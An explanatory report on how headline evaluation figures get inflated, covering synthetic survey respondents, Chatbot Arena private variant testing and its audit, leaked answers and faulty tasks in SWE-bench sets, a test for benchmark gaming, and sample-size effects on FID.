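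The largest test of this kind covers 70 preregistered survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 human participants. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate representative Americans under each experimental condition and compared the differences between conditions with the real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real differences. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. They remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the success.

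However, the simulated effects were systematically too large. Using them to plan a real study would lead to recruiting too few people, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who expects an effect twice its true size will recruit a quarter of the people required.

Correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that they were low for field experiments and for differences in how demographic groups responded. A company that uses simulated respondents to learn which message works best on older women is therefore relying on one of the weaker results.

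Simulated answers may exaggerate effects partly because they vary less than real ones. Researchers often express an effect as a difference divided by the spread of the answers. A difference of 0.12 with a spread of 0.24 is an effect of 0.5, but if the simulated answers have half the spread, the same difference becomes an effect of 1. *Predicting Real-World Quantitative Data with Synthetic Populations* (Ventura and Rodrigues, 2026) suggests this cause, though nobody has yet shown how much of the exaggeration it explains.

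### A "12x" accuracy claim

In February 2026 the survey company Qualtrics reported that its synthetic respondents were 12 times as accurate as leading chatbots. Its paper *Testing Synthetic Data Against Academic Benchmarks* repeats an academic survey about Google Search using the company's own model, ChatGPT-5, Gemini and a human panel. Qualtrics matched 518 respondents from each source by age, gender and how often they used Google. On eight attitude questions, its model's average answer differed from the human average by 0.07 standard deviations. The difference was 0.87 for ChatGPT-5, about 12 times as large, and 0.88 for Gemini.

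For averages, 0.07 is an excellent result. Two random samples of 518 people from the same population would differ by about 0.05 by chance, so the model was close to the best score anyone could expect. But dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. The headline would have been 17x with an average difference of 0.05 and 9x with 0.10, though few buyers would notice any difference between those panels.

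The ratio also depends on the choice of competitor. Qualtrics had trained its model on millions of survey responses, while the two chatbots got only a prompt. A buyer might learn more from a comparison with last year's survey, or with a chatbot whose answers were corrected using a few hundred human responses.

Simulated answers can also match the human average but differ in other ways. The five-point simulator matched the human mean exactly but lost most of the strong opinions. Qualtrics reports that its model's spread and correlations also looked human, but the 12x figure doesn't include them. To its credit, the company advises buyers to insist on seeing distributions as well as means. It also writes that the study "played to our model's strengths" and discloses that it discarded 16 of 600 simulated respondents as faulty.

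Other vendors tend to drop such caveats when they repeat a figure. neuroflash's *Evaluation Metrics and Statistical Reliability for Synthetic Respondents* attributes the 0.07 to a "Greenbook 2026 replication study". Greenbook is the trade site that published Qualtrics' article as partner content, and neuroflash doesn't mention that Qualtrics tested its own product. The same guide describes the Stanford twins' 85% as matching people's own reliability, but the figure means that the twins fell 15% short of it.

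### Easy questions, hidden groups and generous pass marks

A vendor can improve its average accuracy by choosing questions that pollsters often ask. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a panel of digital twins called THESEUS for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. The panel came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger panel reduces random noise but doesn't correct errors in the model.

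Verasight gains from such results, but academic work also finds that accuracy varies widely between questions. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated a Chilean survey of 1,482 people and got accuracy above 0.90 on questions about trust in institutions, but much lower accuracy on other questions. A vendor could publish only the trust results and claim 90% accuracy without inventing any data.

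Familiar questions are also a flawed test because their answers are public. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* advertises an average error of 3.3 points against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen. Those figures could have been in the language model's training data, so the result might reflect recall rather than real skill.

A national total can look accurate because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 30% of one party and 70% of an equally large rival party support a policy, and a simulator returns 10% and 90%. The simulated total is correct at 50%, but the estimate for each party is off by 20 points. FlowingData quotes an earlier Verasight test in which the average error for demographic groups was about 8 points, with errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents.

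Vendors can also set their own pass marks. neuroflash calls a KL divergence below 0.10 strong and one below 0.05 excellent. The three-option panel near the start of this reference, which lost half of the people who disagreed, would rate as excellent, with a divergence of 0.047 in natural logarithms. neuroflash also counts a correlation of 0.90 between two runs of the same synthetic panel as excellent, but a panel that gave the same wrong answers every time would get 1. Elsewhere in the guide, neuroflash gives better advice, which is that buyers can learn what they want to know only from a comparison with human answers that were kept out of the tuning.

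Even a strict comparison can produce a high percentage when the simulator adds little. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specialised simulator had an average total variation distance of 0.045 from people's answers to held-out questions, which converts to an agreement score of 95.5%. Using the national figure instead of the simulator scores 94.4%.

### What independent tests found

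Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas simulated by 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated and how much of the variation a single underlying dimension could explain. The personas' beliefs were much more tightly linked than people's. Real Americans may be liberal about marijuana and conservative about taxes, but the personas lined up along one main divide, without the weaker patterns that cut across it. Demographic traits also explained far more of the links between the personas' answers than between real people's.

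Richer information about each person reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Park and colleagues measured eight known distortions, including too little variety, opinions that correlate too strongly and exaggerated experimental effects. Simulations based on both interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between simulations based on demographic profiles and the human results.

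New questions are a harder test because no model can have seen the answers. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) compared a survey of 420 Silicon Valley developers with 420 simulated respondents from each of five leading models. The survey covered ethics and politics at work, and included many questions that the researchers believed no one had asked before. The models got the developers' demographics and party balance about right. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the simulated ones. Sampling error in the human survey is only about 4 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap.

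The five models resembled each other far more than they resembled the developers, so a buyer who checked one model against another could have mistaken their agreement for accuracy. Miklian and colleagues tested a simple method, without interviews or human data to correct the results, and digital twins might have done better.

The Pew Research Center also tested digital twins in a September 2026 report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal.

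Elections test simulated respondents against a result that neither side can rig afterwards. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data typically missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. The polls weren't very accurate either, 14 races is a small sample, and Verasight has an obvious interest in the answer.

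### Uses that the evidence supports

A tool that ranks options about as well as a group of human forecasters is useful when mistakes do little harm. A company with fifty product ideas could simulate consumers' reactions to all of them, drop the weakest and spend its research budget testing the rest with real consumers, as Maier and colleagues propose. Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess simulation for similar jobs, such as piloting a study or choosing which interventions to try. Miklian and colleagues suggest running a simulation before a survey to find out what conventional wisdom would predict, so that surprising survey results are easier to spot.

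The polling company Gallup is testing how closely simulated respondents match real people. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes its partnership with Simile, a company founded by researchers behind the Stanford work. About 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews from autumn 2025, and Gallup compares the digital twins built from those interviews with real panel members. Gallup judged the first results for the general population close enough to justify more work, particularly on topics near those of the interviews. It gave no figures with that judgement, so outsiders can't yet assess it.

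Gallup plans well-chosen tests of how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and how quickly twins go out of date. In the meantime, it thinks simulation can be useful for drafting questions and exploring ideas, but it has ruled out using simulated answers in its published population estimates.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Many of these errors are regular enough to correct. If simulated effects are usually twice as large as the real ones, halving them is a real improvement, provided the rule also works on experiments that weren't used to find it. But the reported match is misleading if a vendor adjusts a panel to a set of human answers and then tests it against those same answers.

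Ventura and Rodrigues, who work for the vendor Synthetic Users, published an unusually candid example. They simulated 400 Slovaks and compared their answers to twelve yes-or-no questions about AI with those from an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people. At first the simulated Slovaks were much more worried than the real ones, and the average error was 18.1 percentage points. The company then tried changes to the panel's instructions and kept those that improved the match on some questions without worsening it on the rest.

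| Test of the adjusted panel | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Questions used for the adjustment | 0.5 |
| Questions set aside during the adjustment | 6.6 |
| All twelve questions, with 400 newly generated people | 10.6 |
| Answering 50/50 to every question | 10.0 |
| A perfect panel of the same size | 2.4 |

The adjustment cut the error by 41%, a real gain on these questions. But a less honest vendor could have published the 0.5, about a twentieth of the error in the fresh run. The 6.6 also understated the error, perhaps because the questions set aside had still helped to decide which changes to keep. Real Slovaks were almost evenly split on five of the twelve questions, so a guess of 50/50 is hard to beat here. The 400 simulated people also gave only 51 different sets of answers. Ventura and Rodrigues call the exercise calibration and do not present it as prediction.

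A correction to simulated answers is more credible when the scorer tests it on human answers that weren't used to fit it. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) asked an unmodified language model each question several times, then trained a small separate model to predict the human answer from all the replies. Repeated replies contain information that a single reply lacks, such as how much the language model's answers vary. On human answers not used in training, the error in population averages fell by up to 58%, and the error for individuals fell by 24% and 27% on two survey datasets.

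A more cautious approach keeps real people in every study. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace human ones but work out when they can make a human sample more precise. In the simplest version, a researcher simulates *N* people, interviews a random *n* of the same population, and uses the interviews to measure the simulator's error:

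$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Here *f* is a simulated answer and *y* a real one. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated people approve of a policy. Among 500 people whom the researcher also interviews, 50% approve, but 58% of their simulated versions do. The simulator is 8 points too high, so the estimate is 60% minus 8 points, or 52%. A bad simulator doesn't bias this estimate, because the second term removes its average error.

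The simulation saves more interviews the better it predicts individuals. If the researcher weights the predictions as well as possible and *N* is very large, a correlation of *r* between simulated and real answers reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction *r*². Adding the simulation to 500 interviews then gives the same precision as about 667 interviews if the correlation is 0.5, or about 549 if it is 0.3. A simulator that gives everyone the most popular answer saves no interviews, even though it would get 75% on the normalised Stanford scale.

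## How much have language-model leaderboard scores been inflated?

Sellers of simulated respondents mostly test their own products. Developers of general language models also advertise scores that outsiders calculate. One of the best-known sources is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operators calculate the scores from these votes, so a vendor can't choose a formula that favors its models, though it can still decide which of them gets a published score.

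### The best of several equal versions

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model *i* a strength *π<sub>i</sub>* and sets its chance of beating model *j* at *π<sub>i</sub>*/(*π<sub>i</sub>* + *π<sub>j</sub>*). On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

Any score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. For a model that wins about half the time, the standard error after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n* points, ignoring ties and uncertainty in the opponents' ratings. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

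Suppose a vendor privately tests *N* equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Measure each version's luck in standard errors, and let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a normally distributed error falls below *z*. The luckiest version falls below *z* only if all *N* versions do, which has probability Φ(*z*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the winner's luck, and its average is

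$$c_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where *φ* is the bell curve itself. The result is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, publishing the best of 10 versions therefore adds about 15 points on average, and the best of 27 adds about 20. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts.

In practice the versions differ in real quality. If that quality has a standard deviation of *t* and each score has a standard error of *s*, the winner's expected lead over the average version is *c<sub>N</sub>*√(*t*² + *s*²). A fraction *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. The table gives the result for 27 versions and a standard error of 10.

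| Real spread between versions | Winner's lead in points | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

A bigger spread between versions therefore raises the published score but lowers the inflation. If a vendor tests 27 very different versions, its top score comes mostly from having found a good one, although "good" here means only that Arena's visitors like it.

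### An audit of Chatbot Arena

In 2025 researchers, several of them at the model developer Cohere, published an audit of the LMArena leaderboard based on about 2 million comparisons. LMArena disputed much of it in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and Cohere's models compete on it.

The auditors collected random battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They traced 10 to Google and one to Reka, a small company. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The auditors didn't know how the private variants had scored, so nobody outside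 Meta and the operators can work out how much Meta gained.

The audit estimated the possible gain by simulation instead. One simulation drew versions from a family with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score. In another, a weaker family overtook a stronger one because its maker could test several versions while the stronger family's maker could submit only one. The audit inconsistently reports the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the formula above, the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Noise after 1,000 votes accounts for only 11, so most of the simulated gain must have come from substantial differences in real quality between versions rather than from luck.

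The auditors also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is consistent with chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so the versions probably did differ in performance.

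Private testing also gives developers data, because the operators share conversations with the developers whose models they test. The auditors estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. This data can help because some questions recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January.

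To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the auditors trained three copies of a Cohere model on different mixtures and compared each with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons. The copy trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the first copy. Both copies trained with Arena data did slightly worse on the MMLU exam than the copy trained without it, so the training had made the model better at answering Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

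### The operators' reply

LMArena replied that the simulated gain of 100 points came from an arbitrary choice of spread, not from Arena's real votes. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the formula gives a gain of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points when the standard error is about 6. This largely settles the dispute over the size of the gain from pure luck in LMArena's favour. But 11 points can still move a model up several places where scores are close.

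LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error and that the difference between them was within normal noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the auditors' complaint that a vendor allowed to choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It rejected the charge of a secret policy, pointing out that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. However, it promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests the auditors had some reason to find the old rules unclear.

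Another dispute was about open models' share of the leaderboard. LMArena said that an early figure of 8.8% had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and that the right figure was 40.9%. Elsewhere LMArena describes a figure of just over 40% as the share of battles that include an open model. Each battle has two places, so if the 40.9% measures the same thing, open models filled between 20% and 41% of the places. The auditors' figure of 29.7% is within that range.

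LMArena objected to the 112% figure because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. The auditors had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that people would have rated the specially trained models as highly as the judge did. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps on Arena-like questions, but the size of the gain in human votes is unknown.

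The auditors found that Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. This is reasonable for a website, but it also gives the leading companies more data.

LMArena also defended private testing. It argued that a benchmark serves its purpose when it helps developers find their best version, and that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck on the score. The first argument holds if the vendor then sells the version that scored highest.

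### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard turned out to be a special version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the operators' statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this model to optimise for human preference. The operators released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons for inspection, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed their rules.

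Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). He gave no estimate of how much this had raised the scores.

The score was inflated because Meta earned it with an experimental model and offered the public a different one. More votes would not have corrected this, because they would only have measured more precisely how much visitors preferred the experimental model's answers.

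### Arena's rules in 2026

The operators have closed much of that gap. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires ranked models to be publicly available. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

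Arena still lets developers privately test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, see the results, and withdraw any variant. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests alongside some 400 public models. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rule on variants but drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

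Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after release, but the rule doesn't specify how many. In 2025 LMArena had proposed a narrower rule that required 2,000 fresh votes only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

How well the rule works depends on whether Arena keeps counting the votes from private testing. Suppose the winning variant collected 3,000 votes during private testing and 2,000 after release. If Arena pools them, the private-testing votes still make up 60% of the total, so an 11-point inflation falls only to about 7 points. Counting only the votes after release would remove the inflation immediately. The policy doesn't specify which method Arena uses.

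The auditors had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants, including withdrawn ones, and to cap the number each developer may test. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it publishes a list of retired models and doesn't let a developer stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Unlike Arena, whose visitors keep asking new questions, most benchmarks use a fixed set. A prominent example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. In each one, a model receives a description of a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to fix it. A repair counts as working if it passes the original developers' tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those that seemed unfair.

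Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests fail unless the solution contains a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. In another, the tests check for three repairs, but the description covers only one.

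That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the unaudited tasks are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

Faulty tests alone make scores too low, because they reject correct repairs. Scores become inflated when a model has also seen the answers. A model that remembers `get_annotation` from its training data passes a test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail. Once the best models have solved nearly all the fair tasks, remembering answers to the unfair ones is one of the few ways left to raise the score.

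OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently relying on memory for at least some of them. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that a later version of the software had introduced. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the record score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. A leak of this size can easily decide which model ranks first. Memory did not necessarily produce the whole rise, since some of the 31 passes may have been good guesses and more than one model held the record over that time.

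To find out whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced some original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini produced details of both when given only a task's identification number. Here the leak was probably accidental, because the projects are public and widely copied, and developers train on public code. The experiment shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many points this added.

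A pass can also overstate quality when the tests are too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They would have rejected many of the AI-written repairs that had passed.

### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

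In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human judgement marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 34.1%. If 27.4% are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of a model's 80.3% pass rate must come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points must.

Lenient tests explain some of those passes, because incomplete repairs could pass them. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to the automated review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed other broken tasks worth 4 to 5 points. In those tasks, the description was incomplete or misleading, or the tests required details that the description didn't mention. The model could have passed them by remembering the answers or by guessing skilfully how the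 project's developers usually work. OpenAI had also found some leaked answers in this set, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

Developers can also exclude tasks that a model may have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged tasks out of its headline figures. That should give a fairer score, but because the vendor decides what to exclude, the score is harder to compare with a rival's score on the full set.

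### How many points does memory add?

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation by removing the tasks that a model had probably seen in training. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers gave a model the beginnings of code fragments from a project and counted how often it completed them with rare words that it couldn't easily have guessed. If it did so often enough, they concluded that it had trained on the project. They then checked whether the repair required by the task was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. On three open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen tasks well.

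Removing the suspect tasks lowered the ten best submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms (a drop from 50% to 40% would be 20%). The effect shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that newer models rely less on memory.

The clean tasks may be harder, which would explain part of the fall. A task counts as clean mainly when later developers removed or rewrote the repair, and code that needs rewriting may be harder to fix.

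Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided this problem by keeping the same tasks but disguising them. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A model that understands the code should still be able to repair it, while one that relies on recognising the project will do worse.

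The disguise lowered the solve rates of four models from 2025 and 2026, most of them small, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect. The models also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps were spent navigating the code.

To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks from March 2026, which were newer than all four models. The models again needed more effort, but they solved about as many tasks as they did without the disguise. This control is the best evidence in either study that familiarity raises scores on the old benchmark.

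However, a programmer who works on Django, one of the 12 projects, benefits from a model that has already learned where everything in Django is, so part of the 6 to 14 points is real quality for that buyer. The disguised score is probably the better guide for a company with private code that no model has seen.

### Lower scores and changed rankings

Inflation changes a ranking only when it differs between models, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The model whose score fell the most lost 8.4 points more than the model whose score fell the least. A lead smaller than that could have disappeared or reversed.

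Older experiments tested for the same problem by rebuilding a benchmark with fresh questions. In a 2019 rebuild of ImageNet, image classifiers scored clearly lower on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. In a similar 2024 test with school maths questions, some families of language models lost noticeably more than others, while the leading models lost little. Both results are too old to describe current models, but they still give reason not to treat every drop on new questions as proof of gaming, since the new questions may just be harder.

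### Do models do better on the tests that laboratories report?

All the evidence so far comes from benchmarks that people already had reason to suspect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for a general effect. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also funded the work and is one of the laboratories whose behaviour the analysis examines.

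They started from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so they fitted a formula that puts everything on one scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α<sub>b</sub>* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ* keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

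Next they divided the benchmarks into two groups: "optimized-for" if any of eight leading laboratories had ever published a score on the benchmark, and "unreported" if none had. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks and the ten best-covered unreported ones. If laboratories train for the tests they advertise, or publish only their good results, models should look more capable when the formula uses the optimized-for group.

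The difference was 0.12 units. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the faster pace they measured after April 2024. At their overall rate, it is closer to a fifth. On a benchmark where *α<sub>b</sub>* is 1 and a model scores about 50%, the difference amounts to 3 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap each time. They did this with each benchmark in turn as the anchor, a test that appears in both groups and fixes the scale. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of the random splits gave a gap at least as large as the original. They conclude that they found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

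### What "optimized-for" leaves out

The definition is easy to apply but only loosely connected to what a company does. If one company publishes a score on a benchmark, that benchmark goes in the first group for every model in the data, including models from companies that never looked at it. A company that trained hard for a benchmark, did badly and didn't publish its score would leave the benchmark in the second group.

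The "optimized-for" label is a poor guide to whether a vendor had an opportunity to game a benchmark. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, has the label because laboratories report scores on it, although most of its problems are private. Branford and Kraft complain that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and promised only verbally not to train on it. That arrangement created an opportunity for gaming, but FrontierMath would have the same label without it.

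A public benchmark can also leak into training data by accident, whether or not anyone reports scores on it. If reported and unreported benchmarks have leaked to the same extent, comparing the two groups will show no difference.

The formula also can't detect inflation that is equal for all models. Suppose every model behaves as if it were *g* units more capable on one benchmark. Then

$$\alpha_b\big((C_m+g)-D_b\big)=\alpha_b\big(C_m-(D_b-g)\big)$$

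If every model's score is inflated equally, the scores look as they would on a slightly easier benchmark, and the fit treats them that way. Only uneven inflation can show up as higher capability. Uneven inflation is also the kind that distorts rankings, so the test targets the more harmful problem, but it can't measure how inflated scores are overall.

### How large an effect could it have missed?

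Ho and colleagues don't report how large an effect their gaming test could detect, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Their average p-value was 0.22, meaning that about 22% of the random splits gave a gap as large as 0.12. Assuming the random gaps follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.10 if the test counted gaps in both directions and about 0.16 if it counted only one.

The true gap would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That is six to eight months of progress, or 7 to 10 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The test would probably have detected a gap equal to a year of progress, but it could easily have missed a 5-point gap, which would still be valuable to a vendor.

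The analysis covered only 19 benchmarks, which limited its sensitivity. Models from different companies also have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. None of the eight laboratories had reported GeoBench scores. Genuine differences like these account for some of the variation between random groups and make gaming harder to detect.

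### Proven cases and a small average

Average inflation across many models and tests can be small even when a few scores are badly inflated. If leaked answers added 6 points to SWE-bench Verified, one of the nine reported benchmarks, and nothing to the other eight, the average over the nine would rise by less than 1 point. Similarly, if one of eight laboratories with equal numbers of models gained 0.5 units, nearly a year's progress, on the tests it reports, the average over all eight would rise by about 0.06.

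Ho and colleagues also deliberately favoured models that weren't heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, and they left out the many systems built specially for SWE-bench Verified. That was sensible for measuring general progress, but it excluded some of the systems most likely to show gaming. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, including SWE-bench Verified, so a vendor couldn't have improved those results by choosing which run to publish.

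Chatbot Arena isn't among the 38 benchmarks, so any points Meta's experimental Llama 4 gained there would not affect the analysis.

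## What must a specification fix so that the score cannot be computed in a flattering way?

A vendor that computes its own score makes many small choices that buyers rarely see, such as how many images to generate, how to shrink them and how to read a model's answers. These choices don't change the product, but some change the score by more than the difference between rival products' scores. An open specification removes these choices because it makes the data, code and settings public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

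### Settings that change an image generator's FID

A specification must fix the number of images, which can affect the score more than the generator does. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated radiology images, kept the generator and the real data the same and increased the sample size twentyfold. The average FID, for which lower is better, fell from 169.5 to 67.3. Repeating the test at one sample size wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the result varied by only about 1.25% between draws of 500 images. The researchers had an interest in showing FID's flaws, since they were promoting a rival measure that moved by only 5% over the same range, but simple arithmetic also predicts the fall in FID.

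Suppose a generator is perfect and its *d* features are independent bell curves with variance 1. The scorer knows the real mean and covariance exactly but has to estimate the generator's from *n* images. For large *n*, the average Fréchet distance is then about

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d(d+1)}{4n}$$

The first part comes from errors in the estimated means and the second from errors in the estimated covariances. With 10 features, the perfect generator scores 0.0375 on 1,000 images and 0.00375 on 10,000, although its true distance is zero. The second part grows with the square of the number of features, so the error is far larger with Inception's 2,048 features.

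Most developers use 50,000 images to compute the score. *Distilling Two-Timed Flow Models by Separately Matching Initial and Terminal Velocities* (2025) instead matched the size of the training set, which was 60,000 images for a collection of handwritten digits. Either choice is reasonable if the developer reports it. Statistical methods can also correct for sample size. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, two corrected estimates based on 300,000 images differed by 0.01 on average across seven generators, while the ordinary calculation gave substantially different values.

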